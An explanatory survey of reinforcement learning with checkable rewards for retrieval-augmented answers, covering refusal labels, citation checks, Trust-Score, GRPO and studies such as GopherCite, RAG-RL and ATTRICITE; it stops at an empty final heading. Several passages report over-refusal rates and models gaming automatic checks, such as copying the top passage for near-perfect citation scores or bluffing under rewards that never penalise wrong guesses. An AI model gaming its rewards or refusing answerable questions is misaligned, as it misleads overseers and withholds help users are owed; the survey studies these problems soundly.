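# Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for grounded, cited and refusing answers

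## The task, the automatic checks and the training method

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search system finds documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its prompt. Language models that answer from memory produce fluent false statements, called hallucinations, and developers use RAG because good documents reduce them. Developers also use RAG so that readers can check an answer against the documents it cites.

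A model given documents can still misread them, ignore them, or answer when they hold nothing useful. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often leading models of the time declined to answer, with and without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that fall is intended, since retrieval is meant to let models answer more questions. But when the documents did not contain enough to answer, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined.

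The model in a good RAG system should give the answer that the documents support (a grounded answer), cite the passages that support it, and refuse when the documents do not contain an answer. A program can test each behaviour, so each can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the answers that scored well. Researchers call a reward checkable, or verifiable, when a fixed rule or automatic test computes it without a human rating each output. The best way to combine the three rewards is an open question. Trainers can introduce them one after another (staged training) or optimize all of them from the start (a combined objective). They can also skip rewards and show the model example answers to copy.

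### One question, five replies

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public, and the search returns three short documents. Document A states that the tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889, during the World's Fair in Paris. Document B states that work on the foundations began in January 1887. Document C states that painters repaint the tower about every seven years. The table shows five replies, two of which respond to a version of the prompt without document A.

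| Documents in the prompt | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | It opened on 15 May 1889, citing A | Good: right, grounded and properly cited |
| A, B and C | It opened on 15 May 1889, citing C | Miscited: the answer is right, but C does not support it |
| A, B and C | The documents do not give the date | Over-refusal |
| B and C | The documents do not give the date | Correct refusal |
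| B and C | It opened on 15 May 1889, citing B | Unsupported: the date comes from the model's memory |

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, count the last reply as a hallucination, even though it is true and would satisfy a user who only wanted the date. They compare RAG to a reading-comprehension test, where answers must come from the passage and not from prior knowledge. They concede that many products are meant to use the model's memory to fill gaps in the documents, but they focus on the strict case. That case is also easier to score, because anyone can check an answer against the documents without having to list what the model remembers, which nobody can do.

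### Which questions count as answerable

A refusal is right only if the documents don't contain the answer, so each question first needs a label saying whether it is answerable. Song and colleagues start from the reference claims that come with each dataset, which are the facts a complete answer should contain. They call a question answerable if some subset of the retrieved documents entails at least one reference claim, and unanswerable otherwise. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. A question with four reference claims therefore counts as answerable even if the documents support only one of them.

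Song and colleagues apply the definition in two steps. A program first searches the documents for the reference answer as a string. If it finds the string, an entailment classifier called TRUE checks whether the passage supports the answer. Skipping TRUE when the string is missing saves computing time. Song and colleagues justify the second step with the question of how many state parks Virginia has, for which the reference answer is 38. One retrieved document describes Virginia's 30 National Park Service units and later mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail, so it contains the string but does not answer the question.

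That second step changes many labels. String search alone counts 779 of the 948 questions in the ASQA test set as answerable, and adding TRUE reduces that to 610. On QAMPARI, another test set, the count falls from 586 of 1,000 to 295. Song and colleagues found much the same pattern among models under either labelling, so the choice may matter little for ranking systems. It would matter more for training, because it changes whether the model should refuse on nearly three in ten QAMPARI questions.

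Joren and colleagues don't use reference claims. They define documents as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them, even if that answer differs from the reference answer or is false. The label can therefore be used in a live system, where no reference answer exists. They collected human labels for 115 deliberately hard pairs of questions and documents and tested automatic judges against them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, was right 93.0% of the time, TRUE 82.6%, and plain string search 80.9%. TRUE was right in 93.8% of the cases it labeled sufficient, but it found only 72.6% of the sufficient cases. Training on labels that miss so many sufficient cases would teach a model to refuse questions that its documents answer.

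### Three automatic checks and how they fail

**Exact match** tests whether a reference answer appears in the output as a string. It is fast and consistent, but it can pass wrong answers and fail right ones. A reply can pass because the right number appears in it by accident, as with the Virginia trail, and a reply of "May 15, 1889" fails if the reference string is "15 May 1889". Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, use exact match as a training reward and note that extra punctuation or a small change of phrasing can keep a correct answer from scoring. Unless the scorer also counts wrong items, a reply can pass by listing five dates, one of which is right.

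**An entailment model** checks citations because the check depends on meaning. The usual procedure comes from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which splits a reply into statements, roughly one per sentence, and runs two checks with the entailment model TRUE.

- Citation recall belongs to a statement. It is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise.
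- Citation precision belongs to a single citation. It is 0 if the cited passage alone does not entail the statement while the statement's other citations still do without it. It is also 0 whenever the statement's recall is 0. In all other cases it is 1.

A statement might cite passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. If passage 2 alone does not support the statement, but passages 4 and 5 together do, the citation of passage 2 is irrelevant and scores 0. If passages 4 and 5 are both needed, their citations score 1 each, and the statement has two good citations out of three.

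Gao and colleagues compared the checks with human annotators and measured an accuracy of 85.1% for the recall check and 77.6% for the precision check. The precision check is less accurate partly because TRUE returns only yes or no, while the annotators could also mark partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which a sentence makes two claims, one passage supports both, and a second passage supports only the second claim. The check treats the second citation as redundant, although a careful writer might well have included it. *ALiiCE* also notes that several passages joined together can exceed the length that the entailment model can read, so the result is based on truncated evidence.

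A more worrying fault for training is that using the check to choose answers can raise its score more than it improves the citations. Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, the automatic score rose from 75.3 to 83.9, but human scores for the same answers rose only from 74.7 to 79.3, so about half of the measured gain was real. The gains were much closer on ELI5, a set of how and why questions, at 10.2 points by the automatic check and 8.9 by human judgement. Reinforcement learning repeatedly selects answers by the check, so the gap would probably widen there.

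A system can also easily satisfy citation checks by copying. Gao and colleagues found that returning the top retrieved passage and citing it earns almost perfect citation scores. They rely on other measures to detect this. The full passage is unnaturally long for an answer, and its first two sentences alone miss most of the reference answers. Training that rewarded only citations would not penalize this copying.

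**Similarity to a fixed refusal sentence** is the crudest of the three checks. Song and colleagues instruct the model to refuse with a set apology, that it "couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results", and then detect it with fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences. Sim and colleagues score the similarity from 0 to 1 and treat a reply that scores above 0.85 as a refusal. The method fails when a model refuses in its own words. Asked who killed the man in the film *Thelma & Louise*, one model replied that the film leaves the matter unclear and that the search results gave no clear answer. The string match classed this as an answer, while human readers and GPT-4o classed it as a refusal. Song and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o as the judge whenever the prompt does not prescribe the sentence. In training, a fixed sentence takes little compute to check and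 is hard to misread, but the model gets no credit for telling the user what was missing.

### Trust-Score

Song and colleagues combine the checks into one number, which later experiments adopted:

Trust-Score = (grounded refusal + answer correctness + grounded citation) / 3

Each of the three parts is built from F1 scores. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

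*Grounded refusal* is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusals and one for answers. For refusals, precision is the share of refused questions that were unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. For answers, precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answered. The score does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

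*Answer correctness* counts only those reference claims that the documents support. For each question,

AC = (supported reference claims that appear in the reply) / (supported reference claims)

Suppose a question has three reference claims, the documents support two of them, and a reply contains one of those two plus the unsupported claim from memory. Its AC is 1/2, while ordinary recall would be 2/3. Song and colleagues designed AC to remove that extra credit for memory. They add up AC over the answerable questions that the model answered, then divide by the number of answered questions for precision and by the number of answerable questions for recall. An answerable question that the model refuses adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator for recall, so this measure also penalizes refusing too often.

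*Grounded citation* is the harmonic mean of citation recall and citation precision, averaged first within each reply and then over all answered questions. Because it excludes refusals, a model can score well while answering very few questions. LLaMA-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.48% of the ASQA questions under one prompt, or about fourteen questions, and scored 86.50 on grounded citation. Its Trust-Score was 39.36, higher than that of many systems that answered hundreds of questions. Researchers therefore report Trust-Score together with the answer ratio, which is the share of all questions that the model answers. This ratio should be close to the share of questions that are answerable.

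Four datasets recur in the experiments. For each question the model sees the top five retrieved passages, of about a hundred words each.

- ASQA asks ambiguous factual questions whose full answer covers several readings. "When did the US break away from England?" has one answer for the declaration of 1776 and another for the treaty of 1783.
- QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears.
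- ELI5, from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", asks how and why questions that need a paragraph, for instance how student loans affect getting a mortgage.
- ExpertQA asks questions that need specialist knowledge and a long answer. Song and colleagues kept it out of training and use it to test whether the training carries over to unfamiliar material.

The reference answers in ELI5 and ExpertQA are long texts, which Song and colleagues break into three claims each. String search works poorly on such claims, so the entailment model decides whether a reply contains them.

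The share of answerable questions, r, differs a good deal between these sets, and it determines the grounded refusal score of a model that can't tell which questions are answerable. A model that never refuses has a recall of 1 and a precision of r on answers, which gives an F1 of 2r/(1 + r). Its F1 for refusals is 0. Grounded refusal is the average of the two F1 scores, so this model scores r/(1 + r). By the same reasoning, a model that always refuses scores (1 − r)/(2 − r). A model that tosses a coin for every question has a recall of 1/2 on both answers and refusals, and it scores the average of r/(r + ½) and (1 − r)/(1 − r + ½).

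| Dataset | Answerable questions | Never refuses | Always refuses | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 610 of 948 | 39.15 | 26.28 | 48.9 |
| QAMPARI | 295 of 1,000 | 22.78 | 41.35 | 47.8 |
| ELI5 | 207 of 1,000 | 17.15 | 44.23 | 45.3 |
| ExpertQA | 682 of 2,169 | 23.92 | 40.67 | 48.2 |

The figures in the third column appear, to the second decimal, in published results, where they indicate a model that answered every question. The last column is a better baseline for judging whether a model knows when to refuse. On every one of these datasets, deciding by coin toss whether to answer scores higher than always answering or always refusing, so a model that rises from 22.78 to 45 on QAMPARI has started to refuse but may not have learned which questions to refuse.

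Prompting alone tends to make a small model either answer almost every question or refuse almost every question. LLaMA-2-7b answered 94.30% of the ASQA questions under an ordinary prompt and none under a prompt that told it to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. The same change lowered GPT-4's answer rate only from 92.72% to 86.81%, although 64% of the questions were answerable. Song and colleagues concluded that models have to be trained to refuse.

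### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each update raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the example, given the words before it. The examples can come from people or from a stronger model, and using a stronger model's answers is called distillation. SFT shows the model what a good answer looks like but gives it no information about which mistakes are bad.

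Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies that information by training on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Each update widens the gap between their probabilities in favor of the better answer, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Song and colleagues used both methods with their own training data, Trust-Align. Both methods use answers prepared beforehand, so the training data doesn't depend on how the model currently behaves.

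Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers that the model itself writes during training. A reward of 0.6 is good for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the method compares each answer's reward with the expected reward. The difference is the answer's advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict the expected reward. PPO also clips each update to limit how far a single batch can move the model.

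Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the critic. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, it samples a group of answers to the same question and estimates the advantage from their rewards, which saves a great deal of memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to one question. That is also why GRPO usually samples far more answers per question than older methods. For an answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

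Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) explains that an answer with a reward above the group's mean has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while an answer below the mean becomes less likely. A separate penalty, the KL term, keeps the model close to a reference copy so that it does not start producing odd text as training increases its reward.

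If four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four succeeds, the mean drops to 0.25, the successful answer gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a success has more influence on training when it is rare.

If all four answers earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to keep the division defined, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes for a setting with rewards of 0 and 1. All four advantages are then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar problem on hard reasoning questions, where most sampled answers score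 0 and the group offers little guidance.

GRPO cannot directly reinforce a behaviour that the model never samples, and this limit is severe for refusal. All answers in a group respond to the same question with the same documents, so on an unanswerable question the only useful contrast is between answers that refuse and answers that do not. Suppose a model refuses once in a hundred attempts and the trainer samples eight answers per question, as Sim and colleagues do. The probability that a group contains at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so about twelve groups in thirteen contain no refusal to reinforce. If the model refuses once in a thousand attempts, the probability falls to 0.8%. If it never refuses, raising the weight of the refusal reward does not help, because no answer earns that reward. SFT avoids this problem because its examples contain refusals whether or not the model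 would have written them, which is one reason the order of the two methods might matter.

Adding several rewards together causes a different problem, because GRPO compares totals. If the Eiffel Tower question gives 1 point for a right answer and 1 for a citation that supports its statement, a reply with the right date and the wrong citation scores 1. A reply that wrongly answers January 1887, when work on the foundations began, but correctly cites document B for that date also scores 1. The two replies get the same advantage, though they failed at different things. Sim and colleagues argue for training in stages because this kind of joint signal is noisy.

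GRPO also applies the same advantage to every word of a reply, so the advantage doesn't show which part of the reply produced it. In practice, credit is assigned a little more finely when several sampled answers share an opening. Sullivan and Koller prove, under mild assumptions, that the updates to that opening add up as if its reward were the average over the answers that begin with it. An opening that mostly leads to failure therefore becomes less likely, even if some of those answers succeed.

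### When answering pays

A reward also fixes, sometimes without anybody having intended it, how sure a model should be before it answers. Let a right answer earn a, a wrong answer earn −b, and a refusal earn c. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns pa − (1 − p)b on average. Answering pays when this exceeds c, that is, when p(a + b) exceeds b + c, or

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Under the simplest scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, b and c are both 0, so the threshold is 0. Any guess with some chance of success then has a higher expected reward than a refusal, so training encourages the model to bluff. If a refusal earns half a point instead, the threshold rises to 0.5. Leaving refusals at 0 and deducting a full point for each wrong answer also gives a threshold of 0.5.

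Those last two schemes are equivalent. Doubling the rewards 1, 0 and 0.5 and then subtracting 1 gives 1, −1 and 0, and neither operation moves the break-even point. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread, so it produces identical advantages from both schemes, leaving aside the small constant. The effect depends on where the reward for refusal sits between those for wrong and right answers, not on whether the reward for errors is negative.

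*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The general rule, with a = 1 and c = 0, then gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. (At t = 0.75 it is 3; the paper prints 2, evidently by mistake.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same rule for training, with 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. These rewards stay between −1 and 1, whereas the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1.

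*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that the rule, like every scheme of this type, gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only half the time will answer when the threshold is 0.85, and will score worse on average than if it had abstained.

### Doubt about the documents and doubt about the answer

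In RAG, the chance p combines two uncertainties: whether the documents contain enough to answer the question, and whether the model's answer would be right. Joren and colleagues sorted model replies by whether the documents were sufficient, then scored the replies for correctness. With insufficient documents, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In other cases, the documents contained part of the information needed and the model filled in the rest from memory or inference. The models already knew many of the answers. They also made errors when the documents were sufficient, for example by failing to combine facts from several passages.

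The score for these cases depends on the reward. A reward based only on whether the answer is right counts a lucky guess as a success, while one based on answerability, like that of Song and colleagues, counts it as a failure. A model can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* deals only with doubt about whether the answer is right, since its model receives no documents.

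The two doubts also interact. Let s be the chance that the documents suffice, and q the chance that the model extracts the right answer if they do. Pay 1 for a right answer to an answerable question, 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Answering then earns sq on average and refusing earns 1 − s, so answering pays when

s > 1 / (1 + q)

To maximize its reward, a model that always reads correctly should answer once s, its estimated probability that the question is answerable, exceeds one half. A model that gets half of its answerable questions wrong should wait until s exceeds two thirds, so it should refuse some questions that it rates as probably answerable. Such a model may therefore over-refuse without misjudging the documents, in which case better answerability labels would not fix the problem.

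Joren and colleagues tested whether the two doubts carry different information. Without changing the answering model, they fitted a small statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict its errors. One version used only the answering model's own confidence, and the other added an automatic judgement of whether the documents sufficed. They used each version to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the added judgement raised Gemma 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by over 10% when it gave only the answers least likely to be wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, a harder set of the same type, Gemma got only 18.4% right overall and the added judgement gave no gain.

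## Rewarding citations: from human raters to automatic checks

A citation reward depends on a judgement of whether the source supports the answer. Paid human raters made that judgement in the earliest experiment covered here. Later experiments replaced the raters with an entailment model, and then with a list of the correct documents. Each replacement made the reward easier to compute but narrowed what it measured.

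### GopherCite (2022): human ratings of quotes

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built GopherCite from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. A program guarantees that each quote is genuine, and people judge whether the quote supports the answer.

A fixed syntax and constrained sampling guarantee that the model cannot invent a quote. Every reply consists of a claim, the title of a document and a quote from that document, separated by fixed markers. Once the model opens a quote, the sampling program lets it produce only text that appears word for word in a retrieved document. After brief supervised training, the largest model already quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this constraint.

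Raters saw a question with two replies. They marked whether each reply was plausible, meaning a reasonable response to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quote was enough to convince them of the whole answer. They then chose the reply they preferred. A reply could meet one criterion and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does and quoted a page containing that claim, so the reply was supported but not plausible. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it gave a date but quoted lyrics that contain no date, so the reply was plausible but not supported.

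Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which reply a rater would prefer. Like the raters, the model receives the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the document, so it cannot detect a quote taken out of context. They used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many sampled answers, with or without that training. The table gives the share of answers that human raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions is a set of short factual questions that people typed into Google.

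| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one sample | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one sample | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 on ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the system produced a single answer. When the system could choose from many samples, this advantage disappeared on Natural Questions, where the best system used no reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the samples less varied, which left less to choose from. They also note that this stage used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so a gap of five points could be chance. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on Natural Questions.

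The system also used the reward model's score to abstain, replacing any answer that scored below a threshold with "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5. A threshold on the reward model's score worked better than one on the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer.

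The system also withheld some good answers to achieve these gains. On Natural Questions, it went from about 80 good and 20 bad answers per hundred questions to about 63 good and 7 bad, so it withheld roughly 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The trade was better on ELI5, where it withheld about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones. Developers can choose the threshold after training, but the language model itself never learns to refuse, because Menick and colleagues trained it always to answer.

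They also found that a supported answer is often untrue. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. Requiring a quote encourages such answers, because a true answer also needs a document to quote, and few documents state that Red Bull does not give people wings. Automatic citation checks have the same weakness because they also compare an answer only with its source.

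### Separate rewards for sentences and citations (2024)

Two years later, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the raters with the automatic checks of Gao and colleagues. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model that rarely cited anything when prompted, on cited answers written by ChatGPT, then trained it with PPO on about 3,000 questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. Their reward has three parts, each applied at the place in the reply that it evaluates.

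- Correctness: +0.2 for each reference answer or claim that the reply contains and −0.2 for each that it lacks, added up at the end of the reply. (On QAMPARI, five correct items are enough to avoid any penalty.)
- Citation recall: +0.2 at the end of each sentence that its cited passages entail, and −0.2 at the end of any other sentence.
- Citation precision: +0.2 at the closing bracket of each citation that contributes support, and −0.2 at the bracket of any other.

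Suppose a reply has three sentences with one citation each, and only the second citation fails to support its sentence. Leaving correctness aside, the first and third sentences earn 0.4 each and the second loses 0.4, for a total of 0.4. If the trainer attaches that total to the end of the reply, every word leads to the same 0.4, including the words of the bad sentence. With a separate reward for each sentence, PPO credits each word only with rewards that come at or after it. Words in the first sentence then lead to 0.4, words in the second to 0, and words in the third to 0.4. The second sentence gets the lowest total, and its penalty does not count against the third.

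PPO's critic could in principle learn the same distinction from one total reward, by predicting a lower total after an unsupported sentence. Placing the rewards locally makes that unnecessary. GRPO would lose the benefit of local rewards because it uses a single advantage for the whole reply.

Huang, Hu and colleagues compared this design with a single reward equal to the sum of the three parts. They also tried both versions in rejection sampling, which samples several replies, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. With the single reward, they chose among 16 complete replies. With separate rewards, they built the reply sentence by sentence and kept the eight best partial replies at each step. This removes a bad sentence before the model writes the next one. The table shows citation recall and precision on two of the test sets.

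| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ChatGPT's answers | 74.80 | 67.99 | 49.69 | 45.71 |
| then PPO, single reward | 75.77 | 70.12 | 51.77 | 49.32 |
| then PPO, separate rewards | 76.30 | 72.38 | 51.29 | 51.09 |
| then rejection sampling, single reward | 74.86 | 68.48 | 54.10 | 48.95 |
| then rejection sampling, separate rewards | 76.71 | 74.35 | 58.75 | 55.03 |
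| then rejection sampling and PPO, single reward | 74.86 | 69.37 | 55.62 | 50.58 |
| then rejection sampling and PPO, separate rewards | 77.83 | 76.33 | 60.86 | 60.23 |

With PPO alone, separate rewards raised precision by about two points over the single reward and made almost no difference to recall. With rejection sampling, they raised precision by about six points on both sets. The best model beat ChatGPT on both citation measures on these two sets. Citation scores on QAMPARI barely changed.

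Reinforcement learning with PPO improved on the model trained to copy ChatGPT, but rejection sampling, which is supervised training on the model's own best answers, generally improved the model more than PPO did. PPO may have been at a disadvantage because Huang, Hu and colleagues switched to a smaller entailment model in that stage to save computing time. Rejection sampling followed by PPO gave the best results.

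These scores come from the same kind of check that supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement, as Gao and colleagues found when they selected answers by citation recall. ExpertQA, which was not in the training data, gives some independent evidence. On it, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.33% for the supervised model to 66.12% for the best model, though this too was measured by an automatic check. A separate measure of factual accuracy hardly changed, from 83.46 to 83.78, so the training improved the model's citations without making its statements more accurate.

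Removing parts of the reward shows that the model improves what it is rewarded for. In rejection sampling on ASQA alone, removing both citation rewards cut citation recall from 77.65 to 49.51, while correctness rose by about a point. Removing the correctness reward instead raised citation recall to 79.42 and lowered correctness only slightly on ASQA, but on QAMPARI it lowered the recall of correct answers from 17.48 to 12.62. Rewarding both goals reduces the conflict between them from severe to mild.

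Huang, Hu and colleagues then read 30 replies from the best model. In nearly two thirds of the citation errors, the model misread a passage it cited, and in almost a third it cited irrelevant passages. One reply in the second group explained quantum spin from memory and cited two of the five retrieved passages, although none of the five mentions spin states. The model should have refused to answer, but the reward gives no credit for refusing.

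Penalizing every sentence without a citation is also crude, since some sentences need none. *DR Tulu* (2025), a later system for writing research reports, has a judge decide whether an uncited claim needs a citation before scoring it.

### RAG-RL: comparing citations with a list

An entailment model is unnecessary if the trainer already knows which documents the model should cite. Some datasets of multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents, come with such a list. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, used three of them: HotpotQA, Musique and 2Wiki. They published the work the following year as *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling seven replies per question, on about 5,000 questions from each dataset. The total reward is the sum of three parts:

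R(answer) = 5 if the final answer equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

R(citations) = 5 × (share of the needed documents cited) − 2 × (number of wrong citations)

R(format) = a bonus if the reply has the required tags and headings, or a penalty if it contains excess text or non-English characters

A reply must have the right format to earn any reward for its answer or citations. For a question that needs two documents, citing both earns 5, citing one right and one wrong earns 0.5, and citing both plus three irrelevant ones earns −1. The penalty for wrong citations stops the model from citing everything. It also sets a break-even probability for each citation, by the same reasoning as for answers. With two needed documents, a right citation adds 2.5 and a wrong one subtracts 2, so citing a document raises the expected reward if the chance that it is needed exceeds 2/4.5, or 44%. With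 four needed documents, a right citation adds only 1.25, and the threshold rises to 62%.

This reward checks less than an entailment model does. It compares document titles with a list, once for the whole reply, and does not test whether the documents support what the model wrote. A reply with the wrong answer but the right two titles still gets the full 5 for citations.

Huang, Madala and colleagues mainly studied the difficulty of the training examples, which they measured by the number of irrelevant documents, or distractors, mixed in with the needed ones. They compared three training sets. One gave every question the maximum number of distractors. A linear set raised the difficulty step by step from lowest to highest. A "min-max" set used the lowest difficulty for the first half of training and the highest for the second. The table shows joint F1, the harmonic mean of the answer and citation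 scores, on test questions with many distractors. The last column gives results for supervised fine-tuning on Musique, which used the model's own correct replies, selected from eight attempts per question.

| Training set | HotpotQA | Musique | 2Wiki | Musique, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.55 | 25.61 | 44.03 | 25.61 |
| All at maximum difficulty | 69.76 | 46.20 | 72.25 | 51.05 |
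| Linear | 73.30 | 51.14 | 75.40 | 51.87 |
| Min-max | 74.72 | 54.49 | 73.46 | 31.29 |

Including easy examples helped on all three datasets, even though the test questions were hard. The citation reward also rose faster during training with the min-max set, probably because a model that sees few distractors can learn to cite before it has to learn to search. When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead, min-max still scored highest on Musique at 56.97, but the linear set scored 50.35, below the 54.00 from training only on hard examples.

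The order of the examples made almost no difference. When Huang, Madala and colleagues shuffled the linear set on Musique, joint F1 was 51.07, against 51.14 in sorted order. Including easy examples helped, whether or not they came first. The researchers did not report results for a shuffled version of the min-max set, where difficulty jumps much more sharply.

This result is about the order of examples, not staged training. Sorting examples by difficulty changes which documents the model sees, but all three rewards apply from the first update. Staged training changes the rewards and can keep the examples the same. An experiment that finds example order irrelevant therefore doesn't show whether to teach refusal after citation. The format rule in RAG-RL is closer to staging, because a model earns nothing for answers or citations until it has learned the format.

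Training on the min-max set with only the format reward raised joint F1 on Musique from 25.61 to 41.75, 56% of the gain from all three rewards. The proportion was the same for the maximum-difficulty set. So comparing a trained model with its untrained starting point is a poor way to measure the value of a citation reward, unless the comparison also includes a model that learned only the format.

The supervised results are also mixed. Supervised fine-tuning beat GRPO by almost five points when all examples were hard, and the two were nearly level on the linear set. GRPO won clearly only on the min-max set, where the supervised version had trouble collecting enough correct replies to the hardest questions. The best GRPO version beat the best supervised version by 2.6 points.

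### ATTRICITE: recovering an author's citation

The narrowest and most recent of these rewards comes from *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, September 2026), which removes the citation from a passage of a scientific paper and asks a model to find the cited paper. The model searches Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and has at most five actions to search, read and select a paper. It does not write an answer. The reward is 1 if it selects the cited paper and 0 otherwise.

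Choi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 350 passages from 2024 papers. On 299 passages from 2025, the trained model picked the right paper 59.8% of the time, up from 49.4% before training. With the same tools, GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% and Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, scored 72.0%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model picked it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Accuracy also rose by about 11 percentage points on biomedical papers, which were not in the training data. Choi and colleagues did not train a supervised model for comparison, so the gain may come more from practice on the task than from reinforcement learning.

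They also tried a partial-credit bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the search results. With 350 training passages this lowered accuracy to 52.0%, and with 1,000 it made no clear difference. The way GRPO normalizes rewards may explain part of the drop. If all eight attempts at a passage fail but some find the paper, the bonus is the only difference in reward within the group. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns that small difference into advantages as large as those that separate success from failure. Huang, Hu and colleagues had more success with partial rewards, but they used PPO and attached each reward to the words it concerned.

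The reward needs no raters or entailment model, and the model can't invent a reference because it can select only papers that the search returned. But the reward measures whether the model chose the same paper as the passage's author, not whether that paper supports the claim. Choi and colleagues examined 100 passages from their test set by hand. The cited paper directly supported the claim in 68 of them and partly supported it in 5. In 20 it was cited as background, and in the remaining 7 it was merely related or the relationship was unclear. In 15 of the 100 passages, the author could reasonably have cited a different paper, and a model that chose that paper would have received no reward.

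*CiteGuard* (2025), which introduced the search tools that ATTRICITE uses, gives an example. The author of a sentence about behavioral cloning, a method of learning by imitation, had cited a 1988 paper on an autonomous vehicle. The system proposed a 2001 paper, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, and human annotators judged both papers relevant. Choi and colleagues leave whether a paper supports the sentence to a separate, later check.

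### What a refusal earns

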